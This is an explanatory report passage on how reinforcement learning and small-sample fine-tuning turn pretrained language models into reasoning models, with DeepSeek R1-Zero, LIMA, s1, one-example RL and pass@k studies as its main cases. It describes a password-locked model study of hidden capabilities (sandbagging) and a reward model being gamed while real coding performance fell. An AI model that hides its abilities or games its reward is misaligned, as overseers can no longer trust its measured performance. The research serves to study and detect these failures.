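| MMLU-Pro, difficult questions across many subjects (%) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| IFEval, obeying explicit instructions (%) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in a set format (%) | – | 49.6 | 12.2 |

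The answers also became much longer. Liu and colleagues ran both models on their 500 MATH questions and found that the average correct answer grew from 621 characters to 4,965. Incorrect answers were longer in both models, growing from 1,039 characters to 8,206, perhaps because harder questions take more work and are more often answered wrongly.

DeepSeek says the model learned to write longer answers in order to solve harder problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the growth may be an artefact of the original version of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000, so wrong answers can grow longer with little added penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this version and with one that didn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Answers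 lengthened at first in both runs, but under the original version they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. The formula that DeepSeek printed for R1-Zero has no division by length, so it is unclear how far this criticism applies to its run.

The sharpest improvement in the run came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped.

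### Four percent of the hours, under one percent of the operations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. The V3 report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, plus 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can process. R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, or 3.6% if pretraining includes the extension. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the RL cost $202,000 and pretraining cost $5.3 million.

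The share of arithmetic operations was much lower. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates V3's training at 2.9 × 10^24 operations. R1-Zero's total can be roughly estimated from its tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, running the reference model on it takes two more, and training on it takes six. With 37 billion active parameters, that is 3.7 × 10^11 operations per token. If the 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, the total was about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.7% of V3's training. If they averaged 5,000, it was half that. This estimate omits the operations that relate each token to all earlier ones, which increase with length, but the share is probably still below or close to 1%.

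On these assumptions, each GPU performed less than a fifth as many operations per hour as in pretraining, where it can process thousands of tokens at once. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time reading weights from memory.

The way DeepSeek organised the run added delays. The run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each, and each round generated 8,192 answers, enough for 16 training steps. A round could not finish until its longest answer was complete, and answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The system then unloaded the model from GPU memory and loaded what the next phase needed. DeepSeek shortened the wait by having the model predict several tokens ahead and by running the slow answer-checking software alongside other work.

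Anyone who rents GPUs also pays for idle time, so 4% is closer to the financial cost. The lower figure indicates how much cheaper the same training could become with better software. Neither figure includes the trial runs on smaller models or DeepSeek's failed experiments with rewarding individual reasoning steps and using the kind of tree search found in game-playing programs.

Smaller versions of the experiment can take very little compute. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised base model from Alibaba, for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs (216 GPU-hours). It reached 43.3% on AIME 2024.

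The size of such gains depends heavily on how researchers prompt the base model. Across five maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. The trained model averaged 51.4%. RL therefore appears to add either 13 points or 51, depending on the prompt used for the base model, but most of the 51-point gain comes from overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

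### Where the "aha moment" came from

R1-Zero became famous partly through one example in the preprint. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. Guo and colleagues reported that reflection and the search for alternative approaches had emerged spontaneously, without anyone demonstrating or directly rewarding them.

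They supported this with word counts. Three experts compiled a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. If the count is per answer, longer answers alone could explain a rise of that size, because correct answers in Liu and colleagues' sample grew eightfold in length. The use of "wait" followed a more distinctive pattern. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

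Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in V3-Base before any RL. Given DeepSeek's template, the base model wrote "Aha! I can use this" in one solution and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in another. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model also reflected on its work, though much less often than a version fine-tuned on R1's answers. RL made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero, but the base model already reflected occasionally.

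Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison cannot show that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly. Reflection could also have helped during training by leading the model to solutions it would otherwise have missed.

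Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 runs that applied RL directly to base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17. Most models acquired it from training data. In OLMo-3, whose intermediate stages are public, it appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pretraining, 4 times after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces, 4.9 times after a further training stage, and 12.4 times after RL.

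In their most direct test, they fine-tuned a small maths model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", until it used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of RL, accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and the word did not appear once in three million tokens. The word is therefore not necessary for the gains, and its presence is not good evidence that RL has taught a model to reason. The study covered only maths and models of up to 32 billion parameters. It also tracked only the word, and a model can check its work without using it.

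DeepSeek's supplement is consistent with inheritance from pretraining. V3-Base was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek added no synthetic text deliberately. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the large amount of maths and code exposed the model to a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". Guo and colleagues write that this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which RL can select the good ones.

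DeepSeek also ran a control to test whether RL had merely brought out reasoning that the base model had learned from the output of earlier reasoning models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, so Qwen2-Math-7B's training data could not have included o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Imitation of o1 therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The control does not show how much the model's performance depended on training data containing people's worked solutions or text from earlier language models.

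The evidence best fits the view that RL selected and extended habits the model had already learned in pretraining. It does not settle whether RL also enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not. Testing that requires comparing R1-Zero-like models with their base models when the base models are given many attempts at each problem.

### Which base models can learn this way

DeepSeek first applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and Guo and colleagues concluded that success depends strongly on the capacity of the base model.

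Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2-Math control and the model that Liu and colleagues trained to 43.3% also had 7 billion parameters. Both had been pretrained extensively on maths. To test the effect of such pretraining, Liu and colleagues applied the same RL method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, and to two versions of it with further pretraining. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

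| Base model | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With further pretraining on maths text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With further pretraining on maths text, then on questions joined to their solutions | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The third version had the lowest score before RL and the highest afterwards. A base model's ordinary test score can therefore badly understate how easily RL will turn the model into a goal-directed policy, especially if the prompt does not suit it.

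*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) identifies four habits that matter for RL: verification (checking one's work), backtracking (abandoning an approach that has failed), subgoal setting (dividing a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the wanted result towards the starting point). Base models that already showed these habits improved more under RL. Models that lacked them made large gains after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples. Because adding the habits changed the outcome of RL, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that they are a cause of improvement and not just a sign of a good model.

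A predictor without these habits would therefore be harder to turn into a goal-directed policy with RL alone, but it could learn them fairly easily from demonstrations. Gandhi and colleagues caution that the useful habits probably differ between tasks, and they don't settle which ones matter for programming, games or creative writing. If a model is trained on scientific text, its data likely already contains many examples of checking results and dividing problems into parts.

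### A goal that ends with the answer

R1-Zero is goal-directed in a stronger sense than InstructGPT. Its training favoured one outcome, a final answer that passes a check, and left the model to find the steps. Within a single reply, it can try a method, detect an error and try another approach. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had further training, also adjusted its effort to the task, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

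However, each training episode consisted of one prompt and one reply, as in InstructGPT's training. R1-Zero had no tools and could not see the result of an action. Nothing that happened after the answer affected its reward, so the training gave it no reason to prefer one state of the outside world to another.

Because the reward did not cover what a user might want beyond a correct answer, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was often hard to read. It scored 12 points below the base model on following explicit instructions. It did about as well as V3 on real software repairs, but scored a quarter as much on Aider-Polyglot, which requires code edits in a particular format. DeepSeek addressed these problems in R1 with several thousand demonstrations, made largely by cleaning up R1-Zero's answers. The first model fine-tuned on them scored 71.7% on following instructions, up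 from R1-Zero's 46.6%, although its AIME accuracy was lower than R1-Zero's, at 59.0%.

This kind of training reinforces whatever the check rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. When DeepSeek later used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising during one run while performance on programming contests fell. Rule-based checks are harder to exploit, but relying on them limits the R1-Zero method to tasks where software can recognise success. Guo and colleagues expected to extend the method to tool use fairly easily, because they thought a suitable RL environment would be easy to build. They had used little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

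## Small-sample fine-tuning: from a thousand demonstrations to one problem

R1-Zero had to find correct solutions among its own 5.3 million attempts. A developer who already has examples of the wanted behaviour can skip that search, and several research groups have tested how few examples are enough, using from 1,000 down to one. But an "example" can be a short answer about cookery or a 150,000-token record of an agent writing software, and a model trained with RL can attempt a single problem two million times. The meaning of a small count depends mostly on what the starting model had already learned and on who wrote the examples.

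### A thousand answers written by people

The oldest of these experiments comes closest to converting a pure predictor. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with responses, without using RL. They took 600 from the advice sites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

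The examples came to about 750,000 tokens. The researchers ran at most 15 passes through them, for a total of about 11 million tokens. Meta had pretrained LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning used less than one token for every 100,000 in pretraining.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA at least as good as DaVinci003 on 65% of prompts and at least as good as GPT-4 on 43%. DaVinci003 was a successor to InstructGPT that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, and 44 met the prompt's requirements.

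Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain this. They suggest that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. Consistent with this, LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though its training set contained no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. The researchers also found that how well the model predicted held-out text was a poor indicator of how good its responses were, so they chose the final version by hand.

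Preference ratings are a weak test of the hypothesis, because a rater may reward a confident, well-organised answer even if the model can't do anything difficult. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) therefore compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of a specific task, using tests with right answers. The task-specific examples worked far better on grade-school maths and multi-step questions. Evidently, a thousand chat-style answers do not bring out everything a base model can do. The result is less damaging to the broader claim that pretraining supplies the ability, since 1,000 maths examples are also very few.

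### Reasoning traces from a stronger model

Two groups applied the same approach to competition maths in early 2025. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and taught it to write long solutions and check its own steps. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 examples, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817.

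| Test (% correct) | s1: before | s1: after | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The two "before" columns describe the same model, but their AIME scores differ by ten points because the test has only 30 problems and the groups ran it differently. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most likely answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random samples. Gaps of a few points between the two methods are therefore not meaningful, but the gains from fine-tuning are much larger.

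Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, the run would cost about $14. Even at peak speed, the GPUs would have performed only about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining a model of this size on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5 takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the fine-tuning used less than a hundred-thousandth as much compute.

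The s1 group collected 59,029 questions, had Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them all, and discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then sampled 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Training on these 1,000 brought AIME accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the original pool. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours and reached 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000.

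An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set as correct, but the researchers kept the others because they wanted to teach a way of working. The training still succeeded, which is good evidence that the model was not mainly learning new mathematical facts. The researchers also raised the model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training. Whenever the model generated the signal to stop reasoning, their software replaced it with "Wait", which made the model continue.

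To test more directly what pretraining contributes, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. Alibaba had pretrained the newer model on better data, with more maths and code. It had also trained both models as assistants, so some of the difference may come from post-training, but the 817 examples were clearly not enough by themselves to produce the newer model's scores.

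LIMO's headline figures make the gain look larger than it was. The abstract reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME and an average gain of 40.5 points across ten tests. Both figures compare LIMO with a copy of the original model that fine-tuning on 100,000 poorer examples had made worse. Compared with the original model itself, LIMO gained 22.9 points on average. On one of the ten tests, the 2024 Chinese high-school maths league, the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although none of LIMO's training examples were in Chinese. That test was recent enough that few of its problems can have been in the pretraining data.

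*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 experiment that "reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it started with an instruction-tuned model and trained it on solutions from Gemini, which had already learned to reason. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, and the student nearly matched it. Ye and colleagues also took many solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and models trained on its output, and used such models to pick the problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 group later replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from R1, and Muennighoff and colleagues report that the resulting model was better. The seven GPU-hours cover only copying a skill that someone else has already produced, often with RL. Someone with a stolen predictor could do the same only if a capable model had already demonstrated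 the behaviour they wanted.

### Seventy-eight records of an agent at work

Solving a maths problem takes a single reply. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach longer tasks with even fewer examples. Each example was a trajectory, a record of a model reasoning, calling tools, reading the results and responding to a person until the task was finished. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 tasks, which were software projects and research work such as analysing data, and repeated each one until it succeeded.

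The 78 trajectories contain more text than their number suggests. They averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. Together they total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu, and tested it on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. Its score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version with 106 billion parameters rose from 17.0% to 34.3%. As a control, they trained the larger model on 10,000 trajectories from a public coding dataset instead, and it reached only 47.8%. Training on two other public datasets made it worse.

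This is the most agent-like of the small-sample results, but it provides the least evidence about base models. GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent and had the highest starting score of the models compared. The demonstrations came from GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained extensively to use tools.

The test may also have been too similar to the training data. The paper illustrates its demonstrations with a request to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, from a basic interface to a computer opponent. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is also to build a Gomoku game, with the same start and end points. If that request was among the 78 used for training, a tenth of the benchmark was in the training data.

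Results on other benchmarks suggest a much smaller general improvement. The fine-tuned model averaged 45.6 across seven scores for customer service, programming and scientific computing, compared with 42.1 for the original, when both had the tools. Without the tools, its lead was about one point. Xiao and colleagues report that tools raised the fine-tuned model's average from 50.0 to 57.2, but the higher figure includes AgencyBench and the lower one does not. On the seven scores common to both averages, the model did about four points worse with the tools.

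### Bringing back an ability known to be there

In all these experiments, nobody knew for sure how much the model could do before fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's performance with the password.

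For instance, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give the poor programming answers of Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model. They did the same for competition maths, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked only slightly better than four. MMLU needed several hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which gives the model little information and is easy to memorise.

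Recovery also went beyond what the demonstrations showed. When the researchers locked one model on both maths and programming, demonstrations from one subject improved performance on the other, usually even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject they had never locked were much less effective. Mediocre demonstrations from another small model, Llama-7B, raised performance above Llama-7B's own level, but it stayed well below the level the password could unlock.

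Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewards without demonstrations. In their simplest method, the model attempted 640 problems and they fine-tuned it on 64 of the best attempts. They repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in total. This recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on maths, because the model imitating Pythia almost never solved a problem. When they locked a model into producing random tokens, RL recovered nothing. The reweighting formula predicts these failures. A few demonstrations, however, were enough to restore the maths ability.

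A locked model is probably easier to unlock than a base model is to convert. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their model to do the task well and then hid the skill behind a password, whereas a base model has had no such training. To test how much this matters, they locked some very small models from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number.

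### Two million attempts at one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, using the same problem at every step. Alibaba had pretrained this small base model heavily on maths. Training on one geometry problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Its average across six maths tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

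The choice of problem mattered less than one would expect. Of the 14 problems the researchers tried individually, 12 raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. The model hardly ever earned a reward on the other two, because one was too hard for it and the other had a wrong answer in the dataset.

One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset lists it as 12.8. Before training, the base model got every step before the final answer right in most attempts, and it gave the rewarded answer, 12.8, about 6% of the time. At that rate, about 41% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Each training step used 128 groups, so the first step alone would have produced about 50 groups with something to reinforce. In the puzzle-game experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and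 colleagues, 35 gave even odds of learning a behaviour.

Training on a single problem can still involve many attempts. Each step used 1,024, and the longest runs lasted about 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts in total. That is more than a third as many as R1-Zero made, though by a far smaller model. Most of the improvement came early. In the run on the sail problem, accuracy reached 69.8% after 60 steps, or 61,000 attempts, and 74.0% after another 1,800 steps. By the end, the model's solutions to the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the right calculation mixed in, while its answers to other problems remained normal.

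Over those first 60 steps, the share of MATH-500 responses that put a final answer in the expected box rose from 60% to 97%. The base model had often failed to finish, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from better reasoning with a series of controls.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| No training, sail problem and a solution added to the prompt | 59.0 |
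| 20 steps of training that only made outputs more varied, with no reward | 63.4 |
| RL on the sail problem, rewarding any readable final answer | 65.4 |
| RL on the sail problem, rewarding the listed answer | 72.8 |
| RL on 1,209 problems, rewarding correct answers | 73.6 |

About 29 of the 37 points thus came from learning to finish with an answer that the grader could read. Only about seven depended on rewarding a particular answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, putting the solved sail problem in the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, most of the way to the 79.2% that RL reached after two million attempts at the same problem.

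The effect was weaker in other models. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Training on all 1,209 problems improved it even less, so the model, not the number of problems, limited the gain.

A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), found that RL on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines worked better than any natural one. Wang and colleagues had seen smaller gains, of three to eight points, on school science questions after training on the geometry problem. The transfer makes it less likely that the model merely learned a trick for maths tests, although it could still come from learning to finish an answer, which would help in any subject.

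### Rewards that carry no information

If most of the gain comes from bringing out existing habits, the reward may hardly need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding only wrong answers, 21.4 for rewarding attempts at random, and 13.8 for rewarding the right format.

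Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to the clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should teach nothing on average, because every attempt is equally likely to be rewarded. Suppose the limit is a 20% change in a token's probability. A token at 5% can then rise to 6% or fall to 4%. A token at 90% can fall to the limit of 72%, but its increases never reach the limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards outputs that were already likely. *Spurious Rewards* describes this as a bias that amplifies habits from pretraining. One such habit in Qwen was writing code while reasoning, which happened to go with correct answers.

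Another possible explanation is memorisation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites an experiment that showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On problems Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and looks for that switch in the network's layers. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a third view, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and the model's strength matters instead, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review considers the question open.

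The choice of prompt adds to the confusion because, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out, Qwen's maths scores depend heavily on it and researchers in this debate used different prompts. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group found a "spurious" prompt that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

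These findings weaken the evidence from one-problem RL, which used the same family of models and the same main test. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on the 2025 AIME, which provides a partial check because it took place after Alibaba released the models. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the sail problem, it gained 28.2 points on MATH-500 and 11.7 on the 2024 AIME, but only 4.1 on the 2025 AIME, or about one more correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* likewise notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on the 2025 exam. That exam is harder than MATH-500, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean that the rest of the MATH-500 gain came from memorisation, but the older tests probably overstate how much a model can learn from a single problem.

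Random rewards favour no outcome over any other, so they can strengthen a model's existing tendencies but cannot create a preference it did not already express. Training a model to pursue a particular goal still requires a reward or a demonstration that distinguishes success from failure.

Random rewards may still be useful for measuring how ready a model is for RL. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from different points in a model's training, using either random or correct rewards. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved only with correct rewards. By mid-training, some runs reached high accuracy even with random rewards. A predictor therefore needs less RL as its pretraining advances, so results from a finished Qwen model may not hold for a predictor with a different training history.

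### Changing very few weights

RL can also work when it trains very few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, leaves a model's original weights unchanged. For each large weight matrix, it trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 1, the smallest setting, its adapter is a single column and a single row, with 8,192 numbers in total. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning for RL on maths problems, but that supervised fine-tuning on large datasets could exceed a low-rank adapter's capacity.

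Morris and colleagues went much further, training only 13 parameters of another Qwen2.5 model. Those parameters hold about as much information as a short sentence, which is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the training must have selected among things the model could already do.

Training fewer weights mainly saves memory. Ordinary training updates every weight, and for each one the GPUs must hold several extra numbers, which together can take more space than the model itself. A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights to update, so a developer can train on fewer or cheaper GPUs. The model must still generate just as many attempts, and generating them uses most of RL's compute.

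## Sampling the base model many times: what was already there

Thirteen numbers are too few to hold new mathematics, but an ordinary RL run adjusts billions of weights over millions of attempts, so it might teach a model something new. Researchers can test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should eventually solve every problem that the trained model solves. If the base model never solves some of them, RL has added an ability.

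### How two pass@k curves cross

The standard measure for this test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce noise, researchers usually generate a larger number of answers to each problem, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. If one answer in ten is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

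A hypothetical base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After RL, it solves seven of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 63 |
| 4 | 34 | 70 |
| 12 | 72 | 70 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 70 |

With one attempt, the trained model is six times as accurate as the base model. With 12 or more attempts, the base model solves more problems, because training removed the rare approaches that three of the problems needed. Pass@k measures how often the base model can find at least one correct answer for RL to reinforce, but it overstates how useful the model is in practice, since somebody has to recognise the one correct answer among k.

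### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on published RL-trained models and the models they were trained from. For maths, the starting models were base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on harder ones such as AIME 2024. They gave both models the same prompt, with no worked examples.

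The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two models with especially strong RL training led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and visual geometry, but those starting models had already been through some post-training, so the results are weaker evidence about a pure predictor.

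Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table follows their GRPO run.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
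| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers support a milder conclusion than the paper's abstract, which reports that base models score higher whenever k is large. After 150 steps, the trained model scored slightly higher on MATH-500 even at k = 256, and three of the six RL algorithms the researchers compared matched or beat the base model on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. But none of the six raised pass@256 by more than 1.2 points on any set, while all at least doubled pass@1. On the held-out problems, the trained models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL had made only part of the existing ability reliable.

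The two models also solved nearly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, an RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar check on 29 grade-school problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter base model's most likely answer to each was wrong, and the model got them right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

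*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls the loss at high k "pass@k inversion" and suggests that it happens because RL samples only a limited number of attempts at each problem. Training can therefore commit the model to a common wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one. The loss should then occur mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If so, someone who wants a model for hard, unusual problems and can check its answers may do better with less RL.

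Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model. Its pass@k, by contrast, stayed well above the base model's at every k they tested. The fine-tuning had evidently taught it solutions that the base model would rarely find.

### How the trained model's choices look to the base model

Yue and colleagues checked whether RL had introduced new reasoning by measuring the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the base model gave the tokens a probability of about one half on average. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the perplexity range for the base model's own answers, so they were ordinary outputs for the base model.

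This check covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even if the base model would almost never produce a decisive step. A single token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 1.4%.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked at individual tokens instead. They had three base models write solutions to MATH-500 problems, always taking the most probable token, and recorded which token an RL-trained version would have chosen at each position. One base model had two RL-trained versions, so there were four pairs. Within each pair, the choices differed at only 1–4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was on average about the base model's second most likely token. It was nearly always among the top five, with exceptions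 at 0.01–0.12% of all positions. The differences clustered where the base model spread its probability over several continuations, and entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was 8 to 13 times as high there as at other positions.

The researchers then generated text with the base models, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model, almost by definition, because replacing every token they disagree on reproduces the trained model's output. Random substitutions did not help, so the choice of substitutions matters. A more informative variant substituted the trained model's tokens only where the base model's entropy was high. This recovered the whole gain for one of the four pairs and part or most of it for the others. The base model's uncertainty therefore largely predicts where RL will change the token, though not which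 token will replace it.

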